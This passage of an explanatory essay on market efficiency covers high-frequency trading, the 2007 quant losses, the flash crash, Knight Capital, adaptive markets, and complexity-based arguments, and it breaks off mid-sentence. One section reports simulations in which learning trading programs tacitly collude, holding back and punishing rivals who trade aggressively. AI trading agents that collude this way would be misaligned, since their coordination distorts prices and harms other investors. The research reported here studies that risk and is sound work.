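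*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) provides more evidence that the advantage is mostly speed. The study covers 16 high-frequency firms that traded 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. Performance is measured by the Sharpe ratio, a firm's average yearly return above the safe rate divided by the typical variation in that return. The median firm had a ratio of 1.6 and the best firms had ratios above 11, compared with roughly 0.4 for the American stock market over the long run. One firm in the sample, Virtu, told investors it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days.

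The fastest firms earned by far the most, but they didn't earn more per krona traded. Apparently they reached more opportunities first and were no better at judging prices. Being faster than rivals mattered more than absolute speed. When the Stockholm exchange began selling quicker connections, firms that moved up the speed ranking did better. The leading firm's reaction time fell from 62 to 10 millionths of a second over five years, yet a few firms kept earning most of the money.

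High-frequency trading firms' profits come from other traders. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) found that these firms made more than $23 million in one month from a single kind of S&P 500 futures contract, partly at the expense of large institutions and small private investors.

In return, investors get somewhat more accurate prices. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, examined 120 American shares in 2008 and 2009 and separated lasting price changes from temporary errors. High-frequency traders tended to buy before lasting rises and to sell when a price was temporarily too high, so their trading made prices more accurate overall. Their trades predicted price changes three or four seconds ahead. Having accurate prices a few seconds sooner probably improves few investment decisions,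 though.

### August 2007

Medallion's arithmetic only works if the bets are independent, and in August 2007 many quantitative funds found that their bets were not independent. These funds used statistical models to buy hundreds of stocks and short hundreds of others, so that a general rise or fall in the market would hardly affect them. During the week of August 6, some of the most consistently profitable funds had enormous losses while the overall market was fairly calm.

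The funds wouldn't reveal their trades, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day the strategy bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better. It lost heavily in the same week as the real funds.

"What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?" suggests that one large fund had to sell its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on American mortgages. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares it owned, and buying back its short positions pushed up the prices of shares it had bet against. Other funds had built similar portfolios from similar models, so they lost money too. They cut their own positions to limit the damage, which moved prices further against everyone. The losses lasted from Tuesday to Thursday, and much of them reversed on Friday.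 Newspapers reported that individual funds had lost between 5 and 30 percent that month. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Under the usual bell curve, even one such day should never happen in the lifetime of the universe, so the bank's model of risk must have been badly wrong.

An observer could probably not have predicted the date, and Khandani and Lo say that no academic work had given a timely warning. The weakness was easier to foresee, because years of competition had reduced the profits from these strategies and funds had borrowed more to keep their returns up. But few people knew how many funds held the same shares.

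Once the selling began, someone who knew the sellers had no choice could have predicted the rebound. Anyone who bought the unwanted shares on Thursday gained on Friday, as did funds that were able to hold their positions. Funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the recovery, like the fund in Shleifer and Vishny's model that has to sell when prices are lowest. In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) conclude that traders who normally absorb such sales temporarily withdrew starting on August 8, when they could have earned the most.

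### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Official investigators found that an investment company had started a program to sell $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures. The program adjusted its pace to the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which increased the volume and made the program sell faster. Many firms then switched off their trading programs, and orders to sell at any price were filled at extremely low offers to buy that nobody had expected to be accepted.

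Some shares of the world's largest companies sold for a penny. Hardly anyone could have predicted that morning that the market would crash, but once it did, people with no special knowledge could tell that a penny was too low. Traders who bought at moderately low prices made quick profits. The exchanges canceled the most extreme trades, including the purchases at a penny. This was fair to the sellers, but it means traders earn nothing for correcting the most obvious errors.

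### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, explained the loss in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that passed customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter used to stop Power Peg when it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept trading without limit. From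 212 small orders, it produced 4 million trades in 154 companies. Knight's engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg began running on those too.

People quickly noticed the strange trading. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that shares of Wizzard Software rose above $14, after closing at $3.50 the night before. Officials at the New York Stock Exchange saw the unusual activity and warned Knight, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group*. Knight could even have prevented the loss. Its own system had sent employees 97 emails about the error before trading opened, but these did not look like alarms and nobody acted on them.

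Knight's losses were largely other traders' gains. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) describes how other firms' computers started trading when they detected the burst of orders. The exchanges reversed some of the trades and let the rest stand. Henrico Dolfing (2019) considers this fair because the people who sold to Knight did so in good faith.

Knight's software was passing on orders, not estimating what companies were worth, so its failure is weak evidence about the judgment of a very intelligent AI. But it shows why success on average isn't enough for efficiency. Suppose a machine judges prices better than any person on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day it bids four times what a share is worth. If someone can recognize that day when it comes, they can predict the direction of the machine's error, so the machine is not efficient relative to that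 person, however much money it makes on the other days.

Such days are hard to recognize. A share can also jump because of news that the observer hasn't heard yet, and someone who bet against every sharp rise would probably lose money. The exchange officials could tell the difference because they could see that most of the orders came from one firm.

### Programs that learn to hold back

Knight's software followed rules that people had written. Newer trading programs can learn their own strategies, and some firms are trying out language models as traders. These models mostly did well in Galanis's prediction markets, but less well in a contest with real money. In late 2025, Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for about two weeks. Two made money, and the other four lost about 30 percent or more. The contest was too short to separate skill from luck, and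 much stronger models have since replaced all six.

If several programs learn to trade in the same market, they may also learn not to compete. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110. Every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If each buys whatever is most profitable given the other's purchases, each buys 333 shares, the price rises to $106.67 and each makes $1,111. If each buys only 250, the price stops at $105 and each makes $1,250. But if one of them cheats and buys 375, the cheater makes $1,406 and the other only $938. To keep such an arrangement going, people therefore usually need an agreement or some way to punish cheating.

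Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested in simulations whether learning programs need one too. Each program knows what an asset is worth, but it can't communicate with the others and doesn't even know that they exist. It uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. For every combination of a situation and an action, it stores an estimate of how much money the action will bring in, and after each trade it updates one of these numbers:

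new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (latest profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on recent experience, and ρ is the weight on future profits. At first the program often picks actions at random, and later it nearly always picks the one with the highest estimate.

The programs learned to hold back and earned more than competition would have allowed. When there was little random trading by others, they did this by punishing cheating. They all traded cautiously after a moderate price move, but aggressively for a while after a large one, as would happen if one of them stopped holding back. Nobody had programmed this rule. It works only if the programs can tell from the price whether one of them cheated, and heavy random trading hides that.

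With more random trading, the programs still traded cautiously, but because of a learning error. Suppose aggressive trading earns $12 on average and cautious trading $10. After some bad luck, a program's estimate for aggressive trading falls to $7. It switches to cautious trading and rarely tries the alternative again, so the estimate stays too low. If good luck instead raises the estimate to $17, the program keeps trading aggressively and the estimate falls back to $12. Only the pessimistic mistakes last, and since all the programs make them, each one profits from the others' caution. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity."

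Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that traders can't collude without an agreement or intent. That is a reasonable objection to the word "collusion", and it may matter in court, but it doesn't change the effect on prices. In both kinds of simulation, the more the programs held back, the less informative the price was about the asset's value.

A price can be less informative without being predictably wrong. In the example, someone who knew that the two traders always stop halfway could see the price rise from $100 to $105 and conclude that the share was worth $110. A dealer who cared only about accuracy would make this correction when setting the price. With random trading mixed in, such a dealer's prices would have larger errors, but an observer who saw only the prices still couldn't tell whether they were too high or too low. The dealer in the simulations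 also tries to avoid holding too many shares, so some of its errors can be predictable.

The extra profits would attract new competitors, which the simulations leave out. Collusion weakened as the number of informed programs increased, so new competitors would probably reduce it. The behavior of more capable AI traders is harder to predict. They might coordinate better than Q-learning programs, or notice others holding back and take advantage.

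### Would cheap AI make markets more efficient?

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, prices reveal more information when research becomes cheaper, and AI makes many kinds of research much cheaper. A large enough neural network can approximate practically any relationship between information and prices. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (Barucca and Morone, 2025) argues that if every trader can afford such a network, traders will find and remove the patterns that simpler models miss, until even an AI can't profit from the information everyone has. Traders would then compete mainly on how quickly they get new information.

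This argument is theoretical, and the theorem behind it guarantees only that a suitable network exists. Barucca and Morone acknowledge that training might not find that network, especially from limited and noisy data. Their argument also assumes that traders compete away any profit they find, whereas Dou and his co-authors' programs ended up leaving some of it untouched, without any intent to do so. Cheap AI seems more likely to improve prices if many independent traders use it than if a few firms do most of the trading.

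Even with a perfect model of companies, trading well would require predicting other traders. Barucca and Morone describe a 1997 *Financial Times* contest in which readers guessed a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average won. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so too, everyone guesses 0. Many readers worked this out and guessed 0, but the average was 18.9 and the winning guess was 13. They lost because they were wrong about what the other players would guess.

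## Does efficiency last when conditions change?

In the *Financial Times* contest, the best guess depended on who else was playing. Andrew Lo, the MIT economist who co-wrote the study of August 2007, thinks a market's efficiency also depends on who is competing in it. Under his *adaptive markets hypothesis*, which he proposed in 2004, investors rely on rules of thumb. They keep the rules that have made money and drop the ones that have lost it, much as natural selection keeps some traits and removes others. Prices are close to efficient when many competitors have had time to adjust to stable conditions. When conditions change, the old rules no longer fit, and prices can be predictably wrong until investors learn better rules or go broke. Lo therefore describes markets in *Adaptive Markets and the New World Order* (2012) as usually competitive but not always efficient.

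Lo came to this view slowly. In 1988 he and Craig MacKinlay found that American share prices don't follow a random walk. In the interview *Andrew W. Lo, PhD* (2025), he says they suspected a bug in their program and then spent ten years trying to explain the result away. He was finally convinced when he met a hedge fund manager whose first trading strategy had used their research. The strategy made money until other funds copied it, and the manager moved on to new strategies.

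Selection can produce a rule that suits only one set of conditions. Advisor Perspectives' *What We Can Learn from Andrew Lo's Adaptive Markets* (2017) describes a thought experiment by Lo and Thomas Brennan, in which imaginary animals each have three young and nest either in a valley or on a mountain. The weather is sunny in 75 percent of generations, and then the young on the mountain die. When it rains, the young in the valley drown. A single animal has the best chance in the valley, but if they all nest there, the first rain wipes them out. The population grows fastest in the long run if three quarters of them choose the valley. It then multiplies by 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 when it is sunny and by 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 when it rains, so its typical growth per generation is

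2.25^0.75 × 0.75^0.25 = 1.71,

or 71 percent. Now suppose the climate changes and it rains in 75 percent of generations. The same habit gives 2.25^0.25 × 0.75^0.75 = 0.99, and the population slowly shrinks.

Fama's account also allows for some predictable returns, if they are a reward for risk or cost too much to exploit. But Lo's account, unlike Fama's, gives a particular reason to expect errors that traders have removed to come back. When a strategy stops making money, the funds that use it close or switch to something else, and the pattern they were correcting can reappear. Lo also expects prices to be more accurate where there are more knowledgeable competitors. Nearly everyone values a ten-year government bond with the same formula, while an ancient Greek vase has only a few potential buyers, who may disagree widely about its price.

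### Three strategies in one market

The simplest models of this kind deal only with the number of traders. In the Minority Game, players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) explains that below a certain number of players, the game has patterns that others can exploit, so new players join. Above that number, players lose money and leave. The market therefore stays near the point where the patterns just disappear, much as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

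*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates a market in which different kinds of traders can buy a bond that pays 1 percent a year or a stock with a varying dividend.

- Value investors estimate what the stock is worth from its past dividends. They buy when it is cheaper than that and sell when it is more expensive.
- Trend followers buy when the price has just risen and sell when it has just fallen.
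- Noise traders have a vague idea of the stock's value but trade mostly for other reasons, such as needing cash.

Each simulated day has four steps:

1. The stock pays its dividend. A rise in the dividend makes another rise slightly more likely. Value investors overlook this, but trend followers can profit from it.
2. Each group decides how many shares it wants at each possible price. A group with more money places bigger orders.
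3. The price settles where the three groups together want exactly as many shares as there are.
4. Each group gains or loses money, so its orders the next day are larger or smaller.

When noise traders have about 43 percent of the money, value investors 34 percent and trend followers 23 percent, all three earn about 2.05 percent a year. Someone who just held the stock would earn 2 percent, so the market is roughly efficient. The table shows how many percentage points each group's average return changes if one group's share of the money grows by one percentage point from these levels.

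| Effect on the return of | More noise traders' money | More value investors' money | More trend followers' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Value investors | +0.27 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Trend followers | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.19 |

Each group's return falls as it gets richer, because its members compete for the same opportunities. Its return rises when another group gets richer, because that group's trades push the price away from the efficient level. These effects change when the money is divided differently. If value investors have 55 percent of it, giving trend followers more lowers the value investors' return, while giving value investors more still raises the trend followers' return. Scholl and his co-authors compare this to the relationship between predators and prey.

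These effects should push the market toward efficiency. If value investors have too little money, they find many pricing errors to exploit and grow richer until the extra profit is gone. But this push is weak compared with luck. Suppose one strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 and another 0.5. Over T years, luck typically changes a measured Sharpe ratio by about 1/√T. The difference of 0.1 is twice that when √T is 20, so it takes 400 years to be reasonably sure which strategy is better. In the simulations, the groups' wealth was often more than 20 percent away from the efficient level even after 200 years.

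Large pricing errors occur when value investors are poor and trend followers are rich. A rising price makes trend followers buy, which raises it further, and value investors don't have enough money to stop them. In one simulated history of 200 years, the wealth of the three groups of traders explained 33 percent of the variation in mispricing and 79 percent of the variation in volatility. Volatility was highest when value investors had just lost a lot of money and trend followers still had plenty. Similarly, the fund in Shleifer and Vishny's model has the least money when the price is most wrong.

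Real markets probably correct their errors faster than the simulated market does. The simulated traders never change their methods, whereas real traders can read about a mispricing and understand why it exists. Profits from published anomalies, for example, shrank within years.

### Does predictability come and go?

In 2004, Lo based his own evidence on monthly returns in the American stock market from 1871 to 2003. He measured the correlation between one month's return and the next over overlapping five-year periods. In an efficient market with a steady required return, this correlation should stay near zero. But it rose and fell in long waves, and the market looked more efficient at times in the 1950s than in the early 1990s. Five years contain only 60 months, however, so chance gives each measurement a typical error of about 1/√60, or 0.13. Neighboring periods also share most of their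 months, which makes random errors look like smooth waves. Some of the rise and fall would therefore appear even if the market's efficiency never changed.

Later researchers have either used moving windows like Lo's or fitted models whose coefficients change over time, as *A Test of the Adaptive Market Hypothesis using a Time-Varying AR Model* (2012) does for the Tokyo Stock Exchange. *Stock return predictability and the adaptive markets hypothesis* finds that returns on the Dow Jones average from 1900 to 2009 were highly predictable during economic and political crises, less predictable in bubbles than in normal times, and not significantly predictable during market crashes.

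*Financial Information Theory* (2025) measures how much past returns revealed about later ones between 2000 and 2025. About 78 percent of the time, the measure was below 0.05, a level the paper treats as nearly efficient. It rose during major crises, but it captures every kind of dependence, including the tendency of large moves to follow other large moves. It could therefore rise in a crisis even if nobody could predict the direction of the next move.

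In a more ambitious search for periods of inefficiency, *Pockets of Predictability* (Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann, 2023) reported that American stock returns are unpredictable most of the time but predictable in short "pockets." (This is Leland Farmer, not the J. Doyne Farmer who worked on the simulations.) The study forecast returns from variables such as interest rates, and counted a day as part of a pocket if these forecasts were doing better than the historical average. But a replication with the same main title (Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues, 2024) found that the original program had used later data, which nobody had at the time, to decide which days were in a pocket.

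Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024), in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, admitted the error. They argued that pockets could exist even if nobody could recognize them in time, and that people could in fact recognize them with more cautious forecasts. Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, then tried 19,440 versions of the new method, and most were not significantly better than the historical average. Restoring one detail that Farmer and his co-authors had dropped as unimportant cut a strategy's alpha from 4.51 to 1.65 percent a year. The forecasts were also much weaker after 1990, when a trading cost of 0.1 percent was enough to remove any significant alpha.

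A temporary inefficiency that only later data can reveal doesn't make the market inefficient relative to anyone trading at the time. There is good evidence that markets have become more efficient over the decades, but much less evidence that anyone can tell when they are temporarily inefficient.

### Is the hypothesis too flexible?

In his Advisor Perspectives review, Laurence Siegel argues that Lo's idea is not really a hypothesis. According to the philosopher Karl Popper, a scientific hypothesis has to rule something out. If returns become predictable, Lo can say that conditions have changed, and if they don't, he can say that investors have adapted. The Dow Jones results fit his hypothesis, but so would the opposite results, because it doesn't specify in advance whether crises or crashes should make returns more predictable.

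Lo replies in *Andrew W. Lo, PhD* that no single regression can test his hypothesis. He compares the work to that of an ecologist, who spends months recording which species live in a forest and which eat which before modeling whether the forest will survive. Lo concedes that his hypothesis has much less empirical support than Fama's.

Siegel seems right about the general hypothesis, but he is too generous to Fama's when he says that a single lasting profit opportunity would refute it, because a defender could still blame the model of risk. Specific models of adaptation are easier to test. In Scholl and colleagues' model, prices are least accurate when value investors are short of money. A regulator could check this with ownership records, which few researchers can get. Others have tried to make the hypothesis more precise. Lo and Zhang develop its mathematics in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*,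 and *The Network Adaptive Market Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a formula for a market's efficiency based on how persistent its own price movements are and how much information reaches it from other markets.

### The stock market in early 2020

American authorities confirmed the country's first case of COVID-19 on January 21, 2020. On February 19, the S&P 500 closed at a record high. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to move, stood at about 14, below its historical average of 20, according to *The Market Underappreciated the Risk of a Pandemic*, from the Tuck School of Business. By March 23, shares had lost about a third of their value.

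Some outsiders saw this coming. The LessWrong post *Refactoring EMH* is by someone who had once worked on a computer model of pandemic flu and sold all their stocks at the end of January. It mentions that Wei Dai, another LessWrong member, made a 700 percent profit by betting on a crash. Yudkowsky had long believed in efficient markets, but by mid-March he was wondering whether they fail to respond efficiently to some kinds of unusual events. The economist Robin Hanson asked him what his better theory was.

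The economist Scott Sumner, who had leaned toward the market's view in February, wrote on Econlib in April that he had been wrong. His confidence in the hypothesis fell "only a little bit," because China had quickly brought its outbreak under control, the earlier SARS outbreak had done little damage outside China, and the United States had only 15 known cases on February 20. Sumner also couldn't see how to profit from the lesson, since markets might just as easily overreact to the next virus.

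Investors could have seen some chance of a disaster even with prices near their record. A 5 percent chance that shares would lose a third of their value would have lowered prices by only about 1.7 percent, while a 50 percent chance would have lowered them by about 17 percent. Investors apparently thought a disaster was unlikely, and the outcome alone can't show that this was unreasonable.

Several people who commented on Sumner's post objected that there are always some forecasters who are right by luck. One said that someone now credited with predicting the pandemic had also predicted the last three, which turned out to be minor. Wei Dai's profit isn't decisive either, because he got back eight times his stake, and a bet like that can succeed about one time in eight even in a perfectly efficient market. Another commenter replied that these forecasters had relied on public information, which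 prices should already have reflected. That does challenge the semi-strong form, but only a longer record of such forecasts would show that they were more than lucky.

The VIX provides stronger evidence. Traders can buy VIX futures, which pay more the higher the VIX turns out to be. Cheng (2020) compared the prices of these futures with statistical forecasts that people could have made at the time, and found that the futures were too cheap as the pandemic spread. Someone who bought them on this signal in late February or early March would have made a large profit. A risk premium can't easily explain the low prices, because the futures gain value in a crash and investors should be willing to pay extra for them, as they do for insurance. This was only one episode, but the signal came from a rule rather than from a person picked out afterward.

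*Refactoring EMH* suggests that professionals were slow because Wall Street employs many people who can forecast a company's profits but very few who understand epidemics. Experience had given professionals little reason to learn about them. From 1900 through 2019, American share prices moved by more than 2.5 percent on over a thousand days, and newspapers didn't blame a pandemic for any of those moves. This fits Lo's hypothesis well, though again only in hindsight.

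The market was probably inefficient relative to a few people for a few weeks. Others could not reliably tell in February which of the many alarming forecasts to believe, so the market may have been efficient relative to them the whole time.

### When an AI's conditions change

A commenter on *Refactoring EMH* compares experts in this situation to a system that has moved outside its training data. An AI also relies on methods that worked on past cases. Suppose an AI has learned from the records of 2010 to 2019 to forecast monthly airline passenger numbers, and no airline analyst can improve on its forecasts. In March 2020, anyone who read the news could have predicted that the AI's forecasts would be too high. The AI was efficient relative to the analysts until 2019, but its record was evidence only about years without a pandemic on that scale.

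A more capable AI might read the news too and lower its forecasts. Some people with no training in epidemics did the equivalent in February 2020 by thinking about how fast infections multiply. An AI that can reason about unfamiliar conditions may therefore stay efficient when conditions change. But its record doesn't show that it can reason this way if the old conditions never required it. The claim that it is still efficient needs a separate argument, such as evidence that it has coped with similar changes.

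People's judgment also gets worse when conditions change. Airline analysts had never seen a pandemic on this scale, and their forecasts for March 2020 might have been very poor. They could still correct the AI that relied on the old records, because they knew the pandemic would reduce passenger numbers.

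## How far do limits on computation limit efficiency?

The airline analysts could correct the AI because they knew something its records left out. But people with the same information can also differ in how much they can work out from it. In the absolute reading of Fama's definition, prices fully reflect the past only if no calculation on past prices, however long, would reveal a profitable pattern. Several researchers have asked whether anyone could do that much calculating.

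### A hard problem for an investor

Suppose an investor has $10,000 and a list of 50 assets, each with a known price and a known future gain, and wants a selection that costs at most $10,000 and gains at least $2,000. Checking a proposed selection takes only some addition, but trying every selection takes 2^50 attempts, about a quadrillion. With 100 assets, checking a selection takes only twice as long, but trying them all takes more than 10^30 attempts. The class P consists of problems a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class NP consists of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The investor's problem, known as the *knapsack problem*, is *NP-hard*, which means that a method that always solved it quickly would give a quick method for every problem in NP.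 Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies* describes the open question as whether trying possibilities one by one is sometimes essentially the best anyone can do.

### Maymin's argument

*Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (Maymin, 2009) argues that markets can't be weak-form efficient if P and NP are different. Most finance professors believe that markets are weak-form efficient, and most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different.

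Maymin begins with the search for trading rules in a record of n days on which a price went up or down. A trader who could buy, sell short or stay out each day would have 3^n possible sequences of trades, or about 10^119 for a year of 250 trading days. One of these sequences is always perfect in hindsight, so Maymin considers only rules that make the same trade whenever the last t days show the same pattern of rises and falls. For a single asset, the trader can easily find the best such rule in one pass through the data, by counting how often the price rose or fell after each pattern. For example, if "up, up, down" occurred three times, and the price then rose twice and fell once, the best rule is to buy after that pattern.

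Finding profitable patterns becomes harder with several assets and a limited budget, because buying after one pattern may leave too little money to buy after another. Each pattern has a cost and a later gain, and choosing the patterns that gain the most within the budget is the knapsack problem. Maymin also assumes that traders look further back as the record gets longer, so the number of patterns keeps growing. If P = NP, traders can find every profitable pattern and trade on it until it stops working. Otherwise, the search eventually needs more computing power than the world has, and some profitable patterns remain.

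To argue in the other direction, Maymin shows how an efficient market might solve hard problems. In the problem called *3-SAT*, someone is given a formula such as

(a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d)

and has to say whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes the whole formula true. This problem is NP-hard too. Maymin turns each letter into an asset, so that "a" becomes an order to buy A and "not c" an order to sell C. Each bracket becomes a three-part order, in which filling one part cancels the other two. (Exchanges did not offer such orders across different assets when he wrote.) He places all the orders halfway between the market's best prices for buying and selling, waits a fixed time and sees whether every bracket has traded. An efficient market leaves no profit untaken, he argues, so if there is a profitable way to fill all the orders, somebody will find it and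 thereby solve the formula.

### Does the proof work?

The order-book half has a gap, because nothing in the setup seems to stop a trader from selling Maymin a share of B to fill the first bracket and buying one from him to fill the second. Both orders would then trade, even though b can't be both true and false.

The search half of the argument assumes that prices contain patterns until traders find and remove them. If prices moved like coin tosses, the market would be weak-form efficient however hard that was to confirm. P = NP wouldn't guarantee efficiency either. Anyone could calculate that Palm's price was wrong in 2000, but it stayed wrong because traders couldn't borrow enough shares to sell short.

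A lookback that grows with the record can also give traders the perfect hindsight that Maymin wanted to exclude. Maymin suggests that traders might look back over a twentieth of the record, which is 125 days for ten years of data (2,500 days). There are 2^125 possible patterns of rises and falls of that length, so almost certainly none occurs twice in the record. A trader can then follow a rule that matches each pattern to what happened next, and so buy before every day that rose.

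Even when the search is a knapsack problem, NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases. If prices are in whole cents, a budget of $10,000 allows only a million totals. A standard method works through these totals for each asset in turn, which takes about 100 million steps for 100 assets, or about a second on a computer. The hard cases involve numbers with very many digits. Other fast methods always find a selection with at least 99 percent of the best possible gain.

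Maymin replies that approximation methods matter little in finance, because even if 99 percent of strategies fail, one of the rest could be valuable. But these methods find a strategy nearly as good as the best, so a trader who used them would miss only strategies that barely reached the target profit.

He also predicts that markets should become less efficient as data accumulate, and uses the momentum strategy as an example. The strategy lost 6.56 percent in 1927–1940, gained 3.65 percent in 1941–1965 and gained 5.10 percent in 1965–1989, while the standard database grew from 125,000 monthly records to 1.75 million. Three periods are very little evidence, and one of them includes the Great Depression. Momentum is also a simple rule, and Levy had published a similar one in 1967, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to be why investors missed it.

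Maymin's conclusion is probably true of absolute efficiency, but his proof doesn't establish it. Even if the conclusion is true, a market could still be efficient relative to an investor who can't find the patterns that remain.

### Traders with different memories

Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, build this kind of relativity into the definition. They call a market efficient with respect to an amount of memory or computing time if no strategy within that limit makes a profit. (This is the same Andrew Lo who proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis.)

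In their main example, when the limit is one day of memory, a price moves up or down at random for two days. On the third day it rises if those two moves were in the same direction and falls if they weren't. The cycle then repeats with two new random moves. A trader who remembers only yesterday's move is right half the time, because each move is equally likely to be followed by a rise or a fall. A trader who remembers two days can bet on a rise after two matching moves and on a fall otherwise. This bet is always right on the third day of the cycle and right half the time on the other two, or two thirds of the time overall. The market is therefore efficient relative to the first trader but very profitable for the second, although both have seen the same prices. Longer cycles of this kind can defeat traders with any fixed amount of memory, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption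 about computation.

Traders with short memories can also create profits for those with longer ones. In the model, a correct bet shrinks the price move it predicts, and a wrong bet enlarges it. Suppose a move of size 30 occurs at two points in a cycle, and the moves that follow are opposite. A long-memory trader can't tell the two points apart. A short-memory trader can predict only the first move of size 30, and its bet reduces that move to 29. The long-memory trader can now tell the points apart and predict what follows each, which doubles the profit from 2 to 4 per cycle. If another long-memory trader had gone first, both moves would have shrunk to 29 and remained indistinguishable.

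This is a toy market with one asset and no trading costs, where traders act one after another. Hasanhodzic and her co-authors suggest it resembles the real situation of a day trader and a hedge fund with powerful computers.

### Hiding bad loans

A seller can also deliberately make a pattern hard to find. In 2009 Sanjeev Arora and three colleagues studied derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. According to Maymin, they found that the difficulty of pricing some derivatives can increase how much money buyers lose by knowing less than sellers.

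Suppose a bank sells 100 derivatives, each based on a different mixture of mortgages, and only the bank knows which mortgages are bad. An honest bank spreads the bad mortgages evenly, while a dishonest one concentrates them in ten of the derivatives, which will probably fail. Buyers can see which mortgages each derivative contains, so they could look for ten derivatives that share suspiciously many mortgages. But there are about 17 trillion groups of ten to check, and larger cases quickly become infeasible. Buyers can still protect themselves by paying less for all 100, but this also lowers what honest banks receive. Prices might then be right on average, but the bank would still know which ones are too high.

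### Building a computer out of orders

Weinberger (2026), in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, ranks traders by the kind of machine they use instead of by memory. The weakest machine has a fixed number of internal states, and the strongest is a general-purpose computer. The sequence 123456789101112…, made by writing the whole numbers one after another, contains every string of digits as often as a random sequence would. Mathematicians have proved that a machine with a fixed number of states can't win by betting on the next digit, but a general-purpose computer can predict every digit by counting.

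Real markets seem to be easier than this. Weinberger points out that very simple rules have earned billions of dollars, though such opportunities tend to disappear. At HSBC in 1992, one trader's full-time job was to profit from mismatches among three exchange rates. Some months later the bank's computers were too slow to catch them, and the trader moved to other work.

Weinberger criticizes Maymin for neglecting unfilled orders, and argues that they make prediction even harder. Weinberger proves that deciding whether a given order will ever trade is *PSPACE-complete* when brokers' software can choose each order according to how the last one was filled. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes every problem in NP.

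The proof builds a computer out of orders. The number of shares on offer at a certain price serves as a counter. Placing another sell order adds one, and buying a share subtracts one. If the purchase goes through at a slightly higher price than usual, the counter was already at zero, and the software uses this to choose its next order. Enough counters can run any program that fits in their memory, so predicting what will happen to an order can be as hard as predicting what a program will do.

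This shows that people could arrange orders whose outcome is extremely hard to predict, provided that nobody else's trades disturb the counters. Ordinary trading may be much simpler. A trader also doesn't need to know what will happen to every order to notice, for example, that prices tend to drift upward after a company reports good profits.

### Efficient or competitive?

Maymin's recent sequel, *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* (2026), claims that no market can be both efficient and competitive. "Competitive" here means that companies charge close to their costs instead of colluding to keep prices high.

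Companies that collude need to know when one of them cheats. If a company's sales fall, a rival may have secretly undercut it, or customers may just want less. Maymin argues that telling these apart is NP-hard when there are many products and many possible states of demand. If P = NP, companies can catch and punish cheats, so collusion can last. Otherwise, cheating goes unnoticed and collusion collapses. He argued in an earlier paper that efficiency requires P = NP, so on his account a market can't be both efficient and free of lasting collusion.

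The claim has the same problems as the earlier proof, and others. Even if companies could detect cheating perfectly, they might still compete, because Maymin shows only that collusion would be a possible outcome. In his proof that detection is hard, all the companies agree on one fixed price, and his model lets them see each other's prices. They could therefore catch a cheater just by looking at its price.

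Maymin also has to assume that detection is hard in the particular market, so that no quick method does noticeably better than tossing a coin. This assumption is much stronger than P ≠ NP. He argues that it holds for nearly all possible patterns of demand, but acknowledges that it can fail in simple markets and that imperfect detection may be enough to sustain collusion. The trading programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations learned by trial and error to trade less aggressively, which suggests that companies may not need to solve hard problems to collude.

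### What changed in October 2026

P versus NP is still open, but AI has refuted a related conjecture. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* said that there is some constant c above zero such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of letters in the formula. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, describe how OpenAI's AI disproved it with a method that takes roughly

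2^(n × log log n / √log n)

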